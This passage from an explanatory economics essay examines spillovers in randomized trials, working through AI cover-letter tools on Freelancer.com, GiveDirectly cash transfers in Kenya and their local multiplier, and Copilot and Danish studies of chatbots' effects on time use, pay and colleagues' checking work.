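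Access to the tool raised the chance of a callback by 0.43 percentage points, from about 7%. People with access wrote most of their letters without the tool, so the estimated effect of using it is larger, at 3.56 points, or about half of the original callback rate. Cui and colleagues describe both results as significant at the 10% level but not at 5%, although the standard errors in their table (0.20 and 1.70 points) imply that both are just significant at 5%. Without the adjustment for GPT-4, both estimates are about twice as large. The gain in callbacks faded after two months, although the letters stayed just as tailored. Employers may have learned to recognise letters written with the tool. The estimated effect on job offers was too imprecise to interpret.

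### Where the extra callbacks may have come from

The 0.43 points are a gap between two groups in the same market. Suppose that the total number of callbacks was fixed, so that every callback the tool won for one worker came from another. Let g be the gain to workers with access and l the loss to the rest. Then

g + l = 0.43 and 0.849 × g = 0.151 × l

because the gap is the gain plus the loss, and because the callbacks that one group gains are those that the other loses. The solution is g = 0.151 × 0.43, or about 0.065 points, and l = 0.849 × 0.43, or about 0.365 points. Per 10,000 applications, workers with access would get 6 or 7 more callbacks and workers without it would get 36 or 37 fewer.

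This split is consistent with the estimate, but Cui and colleagues did not measure it. At the other extreme, if employers opened extra chats and nobody lost anything, the whole 0.43 points would be a gain. When the total number of chats or jobs is fixed, the share of the gap that consists of other people's losses equals the share of applications that come from people with access. In the earlier example of 100 applicants for 20 jobs, that share was 10% with 10 users and 50% with 50. On Freelancer.com it would be 85%. A gap measured late in a tool's spread can therefore consist mostly of losses to the people who don't have it.

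Cui and colleagues acknowledge that competition between applicants violates the no-interference assumption, but they seem to get the direction of the error wrong. They write that negative spillovers make their estimate a lower bound on the sum of the other effects. However, losses among workers without access widen the gap between them and workers with access, as in the example of the 20 jobs.

Data on the whole market give some support to the idea of a fixed total. The share of jobs for which the employer made at least one callback, hired someone, or received finished work showed no visible change after the launch. If the number of jobs filled stayed the same, any extra jobs for users were jobs that others didn't get. The total number of callbacks could still have risen, because an employer with one job to offer can chat with five applicants instead of four without changing the share of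 jobs with at least one callback. All, some or none of the users' extra callbacks may therefore have come at other applicants' expense.

Freelancer.com could have measured the tool's effect on the whole market by launching it in only some job categories and varying the share of workers with access in each, as the French researchers did with towns. Instead, it launched the tool in every category at once, so there was no category without the tool for comparison.

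### What happened to the letters

Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between the letter and the job post, giving more weight to rarer words. They then compared letters by the same worker to estimate how strongly tailoring predicted a callback before and after the launch. Before the launch, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored was about 0.65 percentage points more likely to get a callback. Afterwards, this advantage fell by 51%, to about 0.32 points. The advantage for job offers fell by 79%.

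A tool used for one letter in six could halve the value of tailoring because employers couldn't tell which letters it had written, and some of the others presumably came from ChatGPT. The tool also helped the workers who had previously written the least tailored letters the most. The best writers gained 27% less than the worst, which narrowed the differences in tailoring that employers had once found informative.

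This evidence is weaker than the evidence on callbacks in one respect, because it compares the market before and after the launch, with no second market to show what would have happened anyway. The results were similar after allowing for a separate change when GPT-4 came out, but general chatbot use was growing throughout the period. The 51% is best read as the effect of all AI writing, including a large part from the platform's own tool.

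As letters lost value, employers relied a little more on reviews. The link between a worker's review ranking and callbacks grew 5% stronger, though the link with job offers didn't change. A shift towards reviews favours established workers over newcomers, whether or not the newcomers use AI. So a new worker may write a better letter with the tool and still lose ground because employers now care less about letters.

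### The price of a tailored letter

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used a longer stretch of the same platform's records, from January 2021 to July 2024. It covered about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which drew 2.7 million applications. Galdin and Silbert had an AI model grade the letters rather than count keywords. The model used nine questions, such as whether the writer had clearly read the details of the post. Tailoring counted double, but a near copy of another letter by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. On this scale of 0 to 18, letters averaged 5.2 before ChatGPT, and those written with the platform's tool in 2024 averaged 11.9.

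Employers also see each applicant's price, so Galdin and Silbert could express the value of a good letter in dollars. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher raised the applicant's chance of being hired as much as a $25.67 price cut did. In the data from late March 2024 onwards, the equivalent price cut was $14.85, 42% less.

The records suggest why employers lost interest. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better letters, even though the average time was only a minute and a half. Among workers who were hired, those whose letters scored 3 points higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, hired workers' letter scores no longer predicted that outcome, and among applicants who used the tool to write their letters, those who spent more time tended to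 score lower. Time spent still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers can't see it and could no longer infer it from the letter.

### Simulating a market without the signal

These comparisons don't show whether employers ended up with worse workers, and AI had also changed the market in other ways, such as by making coding easier. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, a set of equations for how workers and employers make decisions. They fitted it to data from before ChatGPT and then removed the letters from the model.

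In the model, each worker chooses a price b and an amount of effort e to put into the letter. The expected payoff is

P(b, e) × (b − c) − C(e, a)

where P is the chance of being hired and c is the least that the worker would accept for doing the job. C is the cost of the effort, which is lower for workers of higher ability a. More effort produces a better letter on average, with some random variation. The employer sees the price, the letter and the worker's record, estimates ability from the last two, and hires whoever offers the best value, or nobody.

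The platform's data include prices and writing times but not c or a. To recover them, Galdin and Silbert estimated how P varies with price and effort, and assumed that every worker had made the best possible choice of both. In an invented example, a worker asks for $140 and has a 4% chance of getting the job, and each extra dollar would cut that chance by 0.04 percentage points. At the best price, the expected gain from asking for one more dollar (4% of $1) equals the expected loss (0.04% of the profit on the job), so the profit is $100 and c is $40. If another minute on the letter would raise the chance by half a percentage point, that minute is worth 50 cents, so for a worker who stops there, the cost of that minute must also be 50 cents. Someone who writes for longer before reaching the same point must find writing easier, so Galdin and Silbert count that person as more able.

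Galdin and Silbert then estimated that employers valued one standard deviation of ability at about $52. Letters were by far the best guide to ability that employers had. A letter's score had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, while reputation, country and speed of reply together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability between workers.

In the simulation, workers compete on price alone, and employers assume that each applicant has the average ability of people with the same visible record. Employers then hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning price falls by 5%, from $108 to $103. Workers as a group lose 4% of what they gained from using the platform, and the able ones lose the most. Employers have less information but end up better off by less than 1%, because lower prices more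 than make up for weaker hires.

### The assumptions behind the 19%

The simulation removes all the information in letters, but employers in 2024 still valued a better letter at $14.85. The actual effect up to 2024 was therefore presumably smaller than the simulated one.

The model also gives employers no substitute for the letters. They can't set a test, ask more questions in a chat or learn to judge work history better, and the model assumes that they infer nothing about ability from price. Doing any of these things would let them find some of the able workers again. They would have good reason to try, since in the model workers at the 80th percentile of ability are worth $97 more to employers than those at the 20th.

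A more fundamental problem is that the model treats anything that makes it easier to put effort into a letter as ability. The link between writing time and five-star work supports this, and Galdin and Silbert adjusted for workers who write faster. But a mediocre programmer with time to spare would also look able. Another problem is that more than a quarter of workers appear to have negative costs, as if they would pay to be hired. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to newcomers who accept low pay to build a reputation, which the model leaves out.

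The size of the result also depends on able workers tending to have higher costs. The correlation is only 0.19, but it means that competition on price tends to select weaker workers. Hiring falls by 24% for able workers with the highest costs and by 15% for those with the lowest. If able workers tended to have lower costs instead, employers could hire the cheapest applicant and often get a good one.

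### Did the market suffer?

Cui and colleagues observed no change in overall hiring and suggest that employers relied on reviews to make up for the weaker letters. Galdin and Silbert conclude that losing the signal from letters makes the market much less meritocratic. These results conflict less than they seem to, because even when letters are completely useless, the simulated share of jobs filled falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%, which would be hard to see in a graph. The large simulated change is in who gets hired, which the share of jobs filled doesn't measure.

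Galdin and Silbert's own before-and-after figures are similar. After ChatGPT's release, jobs were filled at 97% of the earlier rate and completed at 99% of the earlier rate. The average winning price fell from $113 to $108, close to the fall in the simulation, though applicants were asking for less in general. Steady completion rates don't prove that employers were hiring equally able people, because AI could also have helped weaker programmers finish the work.

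The main disagreement is over how well reviews can replace letters. In Cui and colleagues' data, reviews already influenced callbacks more than letters did before the launch. Moving up ten percentage points in the ranking improved a worker's chances of a callback by about 2.2 points, over three times as much as a letter one standard deviation more tailored. So employers could plausibly manage without letters. But the ranking also determines whom employers see first, so it could influence callbacks without identifying good workers, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that it barely identifies them. Neither team measured the ability of the people hired after AI arrived. Employers' private ratings of their hires, which the earlier trial of résumé software used, would have been more informative than completion rates.

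In the raw data, the average coding job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, so an average application became less than half as likely to succeed. AI was probably not the only cause, but a tool that writes a letter in seconds makes it easy to apply for more jobs. Comparing users with non-users can't reveal this added competition, because it affects both groups.

### When AI makes a signal sharper

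Both Freelancer.com papers describe AI as blurring the difference between strong and weak applicants. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the paper behind the podcast episode, argue that this depends on who benefits most from the tool. In their model the quality of an application is

effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

and the employer wants to know the expertise. Everyone puts in the same effort in equilibrium, so effort reveals nothing. What matters is whether experts get a larger boost than non-experts.

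Suppose expertise, boost and noise all vary equally across applicants. Without AI, the application accounts for half of the variation in expertise. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, AI reduces this share to a third, because the employer can't tell how much the tool helped each applicant. If non-experts get more help, with a correlation of −0.5 between expertise and boost, the share falls to an eighth. But if experts get more help, with a correlation of +0.5, it rises to 56% and the employer learns more than without AI. In this example, AI improves hiring decisions only if the correlation is above about 0.37, so it has to favour experts quite clearly. Cowgill and colleagues mention an informal demonstration in which a trained artist gained more from an AI image generator than a novice did.

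Cowgill and colleagues tested the theory in 2023 with 343 people who wrote job applications or business pitches, and 801 evaluators with relevant experience. Each writer produced pitches inside and outside their own field, first unaided and then with the option of using ChatGPT. Evaluators knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT and estimated the probability that the writer was an expert. The reported effect of ChatGPT was a 4% to 9% increase in screening errors. The 4% is the increase in how uncertain the evaluators were, and the 9% is the increase in how far their guesses were from the truth. The 9% result is fragile because it appears in percentage terms, but the average squared error hardly changed (0.31 with ChatGPT and 0.30 without).

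The result differed by country. Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped non-experts more, and squared errors rose by roughly 17%. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, and squared errors fell by about as much. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people with weaker English need to know the subject to get good text from ChatGPT. The reversal needs confirmation, because the evaluators' uncertainty did not differ significantly between the two groups. Evaluators in this experiment also knew about the AI and could discount only the pitches written with it, while Freelancer.com's employers had to discount every letter.

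Employers can lose information even when applicants gain nothing. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. A trial that counted only interviews would have found no effect, even though the letters had become less informative about the applicants.

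Employers can pay for better information. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, evaluators said they would spend about $2 more per pitch on background checks or market research when the writer had access to ChatGPT. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live interviews and tests, or hiring someone for the first tenth of a job as a trial. With around 60 applicants for a job worth $100, an employer can use these methods on very few of them. If employers choose those few by their reviews, newcomers will have little chance to show what they can do.

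## Cash transfers in Kenya: measuring a whole local economy

Spillovers can also help people. When a charity gives cash to poor households, the households spend some of it in shops whose owners received none. A trial that compares recipients with those owners will understate the programme's benefits, because the owners gained too. But recipients' spending could also raise prices for everyone else. The Center for Global Development's *Cash Transfers Cure Poverty. Side-Effects Vary. Symptoms May Return When Treatment Stops* (2018) describes a heated debate over whether an earlier cash programme in Kenya had harmed recipients' neighbours.

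Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, surveyed households, firms and markets across a large rural area of Kenya. They found that people who received no cash also gained a lot, and that prices hardly rose.

### The programme and the two random draws

The charity GiveDirectly, which one of the researchers co-founded, began paying the transfers in Siaya County in western Kenya in 2014. Households qualified if they lived under a thatched roof, a rough sign of poverty, and about a third did. More than 10,500 households each got about $1,000 in three mobile-phone payments over eight months. That was 75% of what such a household spends in a year. In the villages that received transfers, payments over the peak 12 months equaled about 16% of annual GDP, which was enough to change wages and prices if cash transfers can change them.

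The researchers sorted 653 villages into 68 clusters, mostly by sublocation, the administrative unit above the village. They randomly assigned 33 clusters to high saturation and 35 to low. GiveDirectly then paid every qualifying household in a random two thirds of the villages in each high-saturation cluster and a random third of the villages in each low-saturation cluster.

Unlike the French experiment, this one gave the programme to everyone who qualified in a treated village, so the researchers could not separate the effect of a household's own cash from the effect of its neighbours' cash in the same village. It also ran the programme in at least part of every cluster, so they used distance to estimate what would have happened without it.

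### Exposure by distance

The average household lived within 2 km of seven other villages, and most people walked to markets that several villages shared. A control village surrounded by treated ones was therefore partly treated. Lu, Shi and Ding (2026) use the experiment as an example of people affecting one another across sublocations as well as within them, which violates the partial-interference assumption behind most saturation experiments.

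Egger and colleagues measured each household's exposure in money. They added up the cash paid in its own village and the cash paid in other villages within rings 2 km wide, and expressed both as shares of local GDP. With one ring, a simplified version of their equation for recipients is

spending = α + β × (cash in own village) + γ × (cash in other villages within 2 km) + error

Suppose a recipient household's village got cash worth 15% of GDP and nearby villages got 9%. The total effect on the household's spending is 0.15β + 0.09γ. If villages near the control villages also got 9%, comparing treated and control villages gives only 0.15β, because both groups have the 0.09γ term and it cancels out.

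Poorer areas have more thatched roofs and so received more cash, which would make exposure look harmful. To avoid this, the researchers used only the differences in exposure that came from the random draws.

The researchers also had to decide how many rings to include. They had committed in advance to a statistical rule that keeps another ring only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra term. Under this rule, the limit was 2 km for almost every outcome. Committing in advance stopped them from picking a convenient distance, but leaving out a ring means assuming that cash spent there has no effect. Cash within 2 km ranged from nothing to 25% of GDP, so some villages came close to having no programme. When they extended the limit to 4 km and 6 km, the estimates stayed fairly similar but often became much less precise.

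### Gains for people who got nothing

The main surveys covered 8,239 households, typically 19 months after the programme reached their area, and about 3,100 non-farm firms. The table shows annual effects per household, with standard errors in brackets. Dollar amounts are adjusted for Kenyan prices, and on this basis the transfer was worth $1,871. In the household rows, the first column shows the difference between eligible households in treated and control villages, and the second and third columns show total effects on recipients and non-recipients. In the firm rows, the second and third columns show total effects in treated and control villages.

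| Outcome | Treated compared with control villages | Total effect, recipients or treated villages | Total effect, non-recipients or control villages | Average in control villages of low-saturation clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | 294 (60) | 339 (109) | 335 (123) | 2,536 |
| Household income | 79 (44) | 136 (92) | 225 (86) | 1,023 |
| Wage earnings | 42 (32) | 74 (61) | 183 (66) | 495 |
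| Firm revenue | −30 (103) | 322 (138) | 237 (113) | 494 |
| Firm profits | −2 (21) | 56 (37) | 35 (37) | 157 |

Non-recipients were spending about 13% more than they would have without the programme, almost the same increase as recipients. Most of the money seems to have come from wages. Non-recipients' hourly pay rose by $0.19 from $0.70, though this is significant only at the 10% level, and their households did not work longer hours. Gifts explain very little of the increase, since net transfers from other households rose by only $9 (19). Non-recipients also did not borrow more or run down their assets.

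The results for firms are the clearest case of a comparison missing an effect. Revenue rose by an estimated 65% in treated villages and 48% in control villages, because customers carried the money across village borders. Comparing the two groups subtracted one increase from the other. Firms in treated villages did no better than firms in control villages by this comparison, so an evaluator would have concluded that the cash did nothing for local business.

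For household spending, the comparison between villages gives $294 instead of $339, about 13% too low, although the two estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference. Comparing recipients with non-recipients would have been far less accurate. Recipients' spending rose by only $4 more, so a researcher using that comparison would have found no benefit after a year and a half. In France, the same kind of comparison probably overstated the gain.

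Even a perfect estimate of the effect on recipients would leave out most of the extra spending. The area had 65,383 households, with about 5.2 non-recipient households for every recipient household. Annual spending therefore rose by roughly $339 + 5.2 × $335 ≈ $2,080 per recipient household, and non-recipients accounted for about five sixths of that increase.

Non-recipients did not all gain equally. Egger and colleagues' *Supplement to "General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers"* separates households that were too well off to qualify from poor households that missed out because they lived in control villages. Spending rose by $412 (148) among the better-off households and by only $21 (84) among the poor ones, although the poor households' wage earnings rose by $90 (39). Egger and colleagues suggest that better-off households gained more from their businesses and higher wages. Partly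 for this reason, the programme did not measurably reduce inequality within villages.

### Computing the multiplier

The local transfer multiplier is the total increase in the area's GDP, after inflation, divided by the cash transferred. The numbers above are enough for a crude estimate. If spending had stayed $2,080 a year higher per recipient household for 29 months, the extra spending would total about $5,000, or 2.7 times the transfer of $1,871.

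Egger and colleagues calculated it more carefully, because spending changes over time and GDP also includes investment by firms. They worked in five steps:

1. Estimate how each kind of spending changed in each quarter after a dollar arrived. GiveDirectly reached villages in random order, so at any given time some households had received cash recently and others long before.
2. Make separate estimates for recipients, non-recipients and firms, and weight them by their numbers in the area.
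3. Add up the changes over ten quarters.
4. For durable goods, housing and firms' inventories, use the extra amount that people and firms owned at the end.
5. Divide the total by the cash transferred.

They then repeated the calculation with income. Whatever people spend on local production becomes someone's profit, wage, rent or tax payment, so the two totals should agree. The table gives the increase per dollar transferred.

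| Spending | Increase | Income | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-durable goods and services | 1.20 (1.31) | Firm profits | 1.68 (1.27) |
| Durable goods and housing | 0.84 (0.05) | Wages | 0.69 (1.09) |
| Firm investment | 0.48 (0.43) | Income from capital | 0.06 (0.17) |
| Firm inventories | 0.07 (0.03) | Taxes paid by firms | 0.04 (0.03) |
| Total | 2.58 (1.44) | Total | 2.47 (1.71) |

The average of the two totals is 2.52, usually reported as 2.5. Its standard error is 1.39, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 5.2. The programme very probably raised local GDP, since a one-sided test of whether the average multiplier is above zero gives p = 0.03. It is less certain that GDP rose by more than the programme's cost, which would mean a multiplier above one. The one-sided p-value for that is 0.14 for the average and 0.07 for a joint test of both totals.

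The close agreement between the totals is also less reassuring than it looks, because both margins are wide. The main problem is that the researchers had little data on the first three quarters, when people probably spent the most. Household surveys started about 9 months after the programme reached a village and firm surveys about 18 months after, and most questions covered the previous month or less. Egger and colleagues also report the multiplier without counting any effect on profits, wages and other flows in those quarters. Profits are the largest item on the income side, and their contribution then falls from 1.68 to 0.01, so nearly all of it comes from the period with the least data. The average multiplier falls to 1.75, with a standard error of only 0.56. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out early spending, but it is easier to defend than 2.5.

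Other choices raise or lower the spending total of 2.58. Using early spending data from a previous GiveDirectly study in neighbouring Rarieda raises it to 3.14. Subtracting goods that shops bring in from outside the area, which make up at most about a fifth of spending, lowers it to 2.05. The researchers had said in advance that they would estimate a multiplier, but had not fully specified how.

Another check is to calculate the multiplier from textbook theory. If people spend 76 cents of each extra dollar on local production, a dollar of cash creates 76 cents of local income, then 58 cents when the people who earned it spend it, then 44 cents, and so on, for a total of 0.76/(1 − 0.76), or about 3.2. However, the 76 cents also depends on the data from Rarieda. The experiment's own surveys, which largely missed the early months, account for only 30 cents of local spending per dollar. With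 that figure, the same formula gives a multiplier of about 0.4.

### Idle capacity and prices

Higher spending helps people only if it buys more goods, so the researchers checked whether it had merely raised prices. Every month for more than two years, they collected the prices of 70 products in all 61 local markets. They compared prices in the same market when more or less cash was arriving nearby, after removing changes common to all markets. Prices rose by 0.1% on average, and by 0.4% in the month when the most cash arrived near a market. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.2% and 1%.

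Idle capacity is the most likely reason prices rose so little. A village grain mill needs a machine and someone to run it, however few customers come. If the miller spends half the day waiting, ten more customers bring in revenue at little extra cost, and the miller doesn't need to raise the price or buy another machine. The average non-farm firm in the area saw 1.9 customers an hour, and 69% of these firms had only one worker. Firms sold much more without investing noticeably more, and households did not work more hours in total, so people and machines must have spent less time idle.

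This explains why the spillovers differed from those in France. The miller could serve new customers as soon as they arrived, but counselling brought French employers no new customers, so they had little reason to create jobs.

Egger and colleagues did not measure idle time directly, but Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024) later did so in the same area, in *Slack and Economic Development*. Three of the original researchers were on the team. Field staff discreetly watched workers and found them doing productive work 47% of the time in the rural area, compared with 85% in busy Nairobi markets. Among rural firms, 37% reported that they could produce 10% more at no extra cost, compared with 3% in Nairobi.

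Walker and colleagues then built a model in which firms can hire only whole workers. A stall with enough trade for half a worker has to employ a whole one, so it can serve more customers at the same price until that worker is fully occupied, and then it raises prices or hires someone else. In this model, the simulated cash programme had a multiplier of 1.5 and raised prices by 1.3%. When firms could hire any fraction of a worker, the multiplier fell to 1.14 and prices rose by 3.3%. Idle capacity in the model therefore accounts for a good part of the gain but doesn't produce a multiplier of 2.5.

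The price data give the theory mixed support. If idle capacity holds prices down, prices should rise most in busy markets, where firms have less spare capacity. Walker and colleagues found this pattern in the experiment's data, but in the original analysis, prices rose slightly more in remote markets.

### What the distance method leaves out

The method can't detect an effect that reaches every village equally, such as a price rise in every market at once, because more and less exposed villages would change together. Walker and colleagues estimated how much this misses by applying similar methods to simulated data from their model, where they knew the true answer. Estimates that counted only the cash each village received missed about 40% of the total income gain. Including cash received within 4 km reduced the shortfall to 17%. For prices, estimates that counted cash within 2 km missed 67%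 of the increase, and those that counted cash within 4 km missed 37%.

If the model is right, the published results understate both the gains and the price rise. Faridani and Niehaus (2024) reanalysed the experiment in *Linear Estimation of Global Average Treatment Effects*, using a method that assumes spillovers fade with distance. They also found a larger effect on consumption, 22% above the original estimate. Niehaus was one of the original researchers, so no separate team has yet confirmed the direction of the error.

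The experiment did not measure effects outside the study area. When a shop in Siaya sold more soap made elsewhere, the multiplier did not include the manufacturer's extra income. It also left out any loss in the places where donors would otherwise have spent the money. A government that paid for the same transfers with local taxes would take spending out of the economy as well as putting it in, and one that printed the money could cause much more inflation.

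The results also come from a single rural region during a period of steady growth, and from a one-time payment followed for 29 months. Idle capacity may run out if a programme is larger or the local economy busier. In Walker and colleagues' model, transfers four times as large raise prices by 6.2%, and much cheaper travel to the largest markets, as in a more urban area, cuts the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.25. The experiment treated at most two thirds of the villages in any cluster. A researcher predicting the effect of paying every poor household in the area has to assume that the effects keep growing in proportion to the cash. The data are consistent with this up to the levels tested, but researchers can't tell from them when the millers would run out of spare time.

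## AI assistants in offices: time saved by users and work created for colleagues

The grain millers in Siaya could serve extra customers in time they would otherwise have spent waiting, but an office worker who gets an extra report to check usually has to take the time from something else. If a colleague used AI to write that report in half the usual time, a trial of the AI tool will record the time the colleague saved but may well miss the time spent checking.

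A large experiment with an office assistant found that its users spent less time on email, and a Danish study found that chatbots had hardly changed anyone's pay or hours. Neither measured how much time the users' colleagues gained or lost.

### The Copilot experiment

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's programs for email (Outlook), video meetings (Teams) and documents (Word). It can summarise a chain of emails, draft a reply or list what people agreed in a meeting. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which also recruited the firms.

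Each firm could buy at most 300 licences and agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random. Each firm picked at least twice as many workers as it had licences to assign this way, and a draw decided who got one. The researchers then tracked workers with and without these licences for up to 24 weeks through the programs' activity logs, which record when someone opens an email or edits a document but not the contents of either.

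The table gives weekly averages, except for the last two rows, which give the hours between starting and finishing a document. Standard errors are in brackets. Regular use means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Outcome | Average before | Effect of a licence | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.65 | −1.29 (0.19) | −3.56 (0.44) |
| Working hours in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.18 | 1.44 (0.21) | 3.96 (0.52) |
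| Email conversations answered | 13.56 | −0.10 (0.12) | −0.24 (0.30) |
| Hours in video meetings | 5.22 | 0.08 (0.05) | 0.19 (0.11) |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | 0.03 (0.02) | 0.07 (0.05) |
| Hours to finish a document with several authors | 288 | −42 (16) | −73 (28) |
| Hours to finish a document with one author | 158 | 1 (8) | 1 (16) |

A Copilot licence cut the time workers spent on email by 11%, and they still answered as many conversations as before. The estimate for regular users is larger, at 31%, or 3.56 hours. It comes from dividing the effect of a licence by about 0.36, the share of workers whom a licence turned into regular users. This method attributes the entire saving to regular users, so the estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time.

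The logged saving may also be too high. Logged email time starts when a worker opens a message and ends when the worker leaves the reading pane and opens nothing else for 15 minutes, so it excludes time spent reading AI summaries of email in another window. Licensed workers opened about 7 fewer emails a week, but that is only 5% of the usual 158, so uncounted summary reading probably explains only part of the 11% saving.

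It's also unclear what people did with the extra email-free hours, which would include any time spent correcting a colleague's AI-written report.

### Why meetings stayed the same

Workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else, yet they spent as long in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues favour the explanation that workers can change how they handle their own inboxes but need other people to agree to shorten a meeting. The median worker had only one close colleague (about 12%) with a Copilot licence. Dillon and colleagues also consider whether AI made meetings more useful, so that people held more of them and cancelled out any time saved. That should have changed the mix of meetings, but the mix barely changed.

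Suppose six people can replace their weekly meeting with an AI summary only if all six have the tool. If each of a user's five colleagues has a 12% chance of having it, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.12⁵, or about 1 in 40,000. If each has a 37% chance, the chance that all five do is still under 1%, but if each has a 90% chance, it is 59%. Almost all of the benefit would come late in adoption, so a trial with few licences would miss it. In the formula from the first section, this gain belongs to the third bracket, the change in users' own results as the tool spreads. In real meetings, not everyone needs the tool, because one person with Copilot can send the summary to everyone else.

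Even if some meetings got shorter, the trial could have missed it. When a licensed and an unlicensed worker attend the same meeting and it ends 15 minutes early, both save 15 minutes, so comparing them shows no difference. The comparison of shops in treated and control villages in Kenya failed for the same reason.

Dillon et al. also split workers into two halves by the share of their close colleagues who had Copilot. In the half with more licensed colleagues, the share averaged 37%. A licence sped up documents with several authors by 54 hours (standard error 17) in that half and 18 hours (standard error 25) in the other, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Meetings didn't get shorter in either half. This is a weak test of the effects of full adoption, because firms hadn't varied the share of licensed colleagues at random and 37% is far from a whole team.

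### Checking, reassignment and redesign

AI can change an organisation in ways that have different consequences for a trial of individual licences.

| Change in the organisation | Example | What a trial of individual licences records |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues check and repair AI-assisted work | A manager corrects the figures in an AI-written report | The writer's saving, but not the manager's loss |
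| Tasks move from one person to another | An analyst drafts contracts that a lawyer used to draft | The analyst's extra output, but not the change in the lawyer's job |
| A whole team reorganises its work | A team replaces its weekly meeting with AI summaries | Usually nothing, because too few people have the tool |

Even if the managers and lawyers in these examples were in the trial, it would still miss the work created for them. In the Copilot experiment, a licence saved its holder about 77 minutes of email a week, and the average worker had seven close colleagues. Suppose that each licence also created 11 minutes of checking a week for each of those seven people. If everyone had a licence, each worker would save 77 minutes and spend 77 minutes checking, so the firm would save no time. But if 12% of colleagues had licences, licensed and unlicensed workers would each lose about 9 minutes.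 This loss would cancel out when the two groups were compared, so the measured saving would still be 77 minutes.

Nobody has shown that the extra work for coworkers took anywhere near 11 minutes. The logs could have provided a rough estimate, since they include how many of other people's documents each worker reads or edits. Dillon and colleagues used this figure to help predict who would take up Copilot. The same figure for unlicensed coworkers of licensed users would indicate whether those coworkers had more to check.

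One trial, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), did measure a kind of repair work. The online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to a random selection of its customer service agents, and the researchers found no significant effect on the number of customers who came back with the same problem within three days. This is a good measure because it counts returning customers whichever agent answers them, so it includes work passed on to colleagues. The count leaves out customers who gave up, though, and most offices keep no comparable record of reports that come back for correction.

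AI users may also save their colleagues time. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that using AI for work tasks made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help. If they do ask less, their colleagues will be interrupted less, and a trial that measures only users will understate the benefit. But new staff probably learned the job through some of those conversations. The study measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many fewer questions people asked.

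### Pay, hours and new tasks in Denmark

Payroll records cover everybody, including people who don't use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked such records to surveys of Danish workers. They revised the paper in March 2026 as *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. The main survey, from late 2024, covers about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were all in one of 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, software development and teaching.

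Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% if it didn't, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Two years later, the difference between the groups' changes was about zero. The confidence intervals in the revised paper rule out average effects larger than 2%, while those in the 2025 version ruled out effects larger than 1%. Pay didn't rise measurably even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

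The 2025 version puts the average time saved at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Payroll data could easily miss a saving that small. If employers passed a third of it on to workers, pay would rise by 1%, which the revised estimate can't rule out. Hours wouldn't fall if people filled the time with other work, and 85% of users said they did. Payroll data is even less likely to show extra work for colleagues. A salaried teacher who spends Sunday evening checking essays for AI has the same recorded pay and hours as before.

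In the survey, even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users said that AI had given them new work, and 8% had taken on entirely new kinds of task. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them or offered training, about 17% had taken on entirely new kinds of task. About 35% of all the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing quality or making sure that people followed ethical and legal rules.

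Among workers who had never used a chatbot, 4% reported that AI had created new work for them. The figure for teachers was 10%, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI.

This is evidence of a spillover, but the spillover is probably small. If there were as many non-users as users, and users saved 3% of their time, the affected 4% of non-users would each have to lose about 28 hours a week to cancel the saving. AI use could still have created more work for other users, such as a manager who uses a chatbot and also has to check what the staff produce with theirs. The survey counted people with new work but did not measure the hours it took, and the teachers' extra work came from students, so the survey provides little evidence of how much work AI users pass to their colleagues.

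Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that comparing users with non-users can't reveal an effect on both, so they looked for one in other ways. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots did about as well as non-users elsewhere. The 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark held steady at 20%, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots hadn't affected their pay. This is good evidence that AI had done little to non-users' pay or employment by the end of 2024. They also argue on theoretical grounds that users affect non-users only if the users' own pay or employment changes. That makes sense for wages, but a bad report can create work for a colleague without changing either person's pay or employment.

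### Giving the tool to whole teams and firms

A trial that randomises whole teams can capture the time members spend checking each other's work and any new way of working that requires everyone to have the tool.

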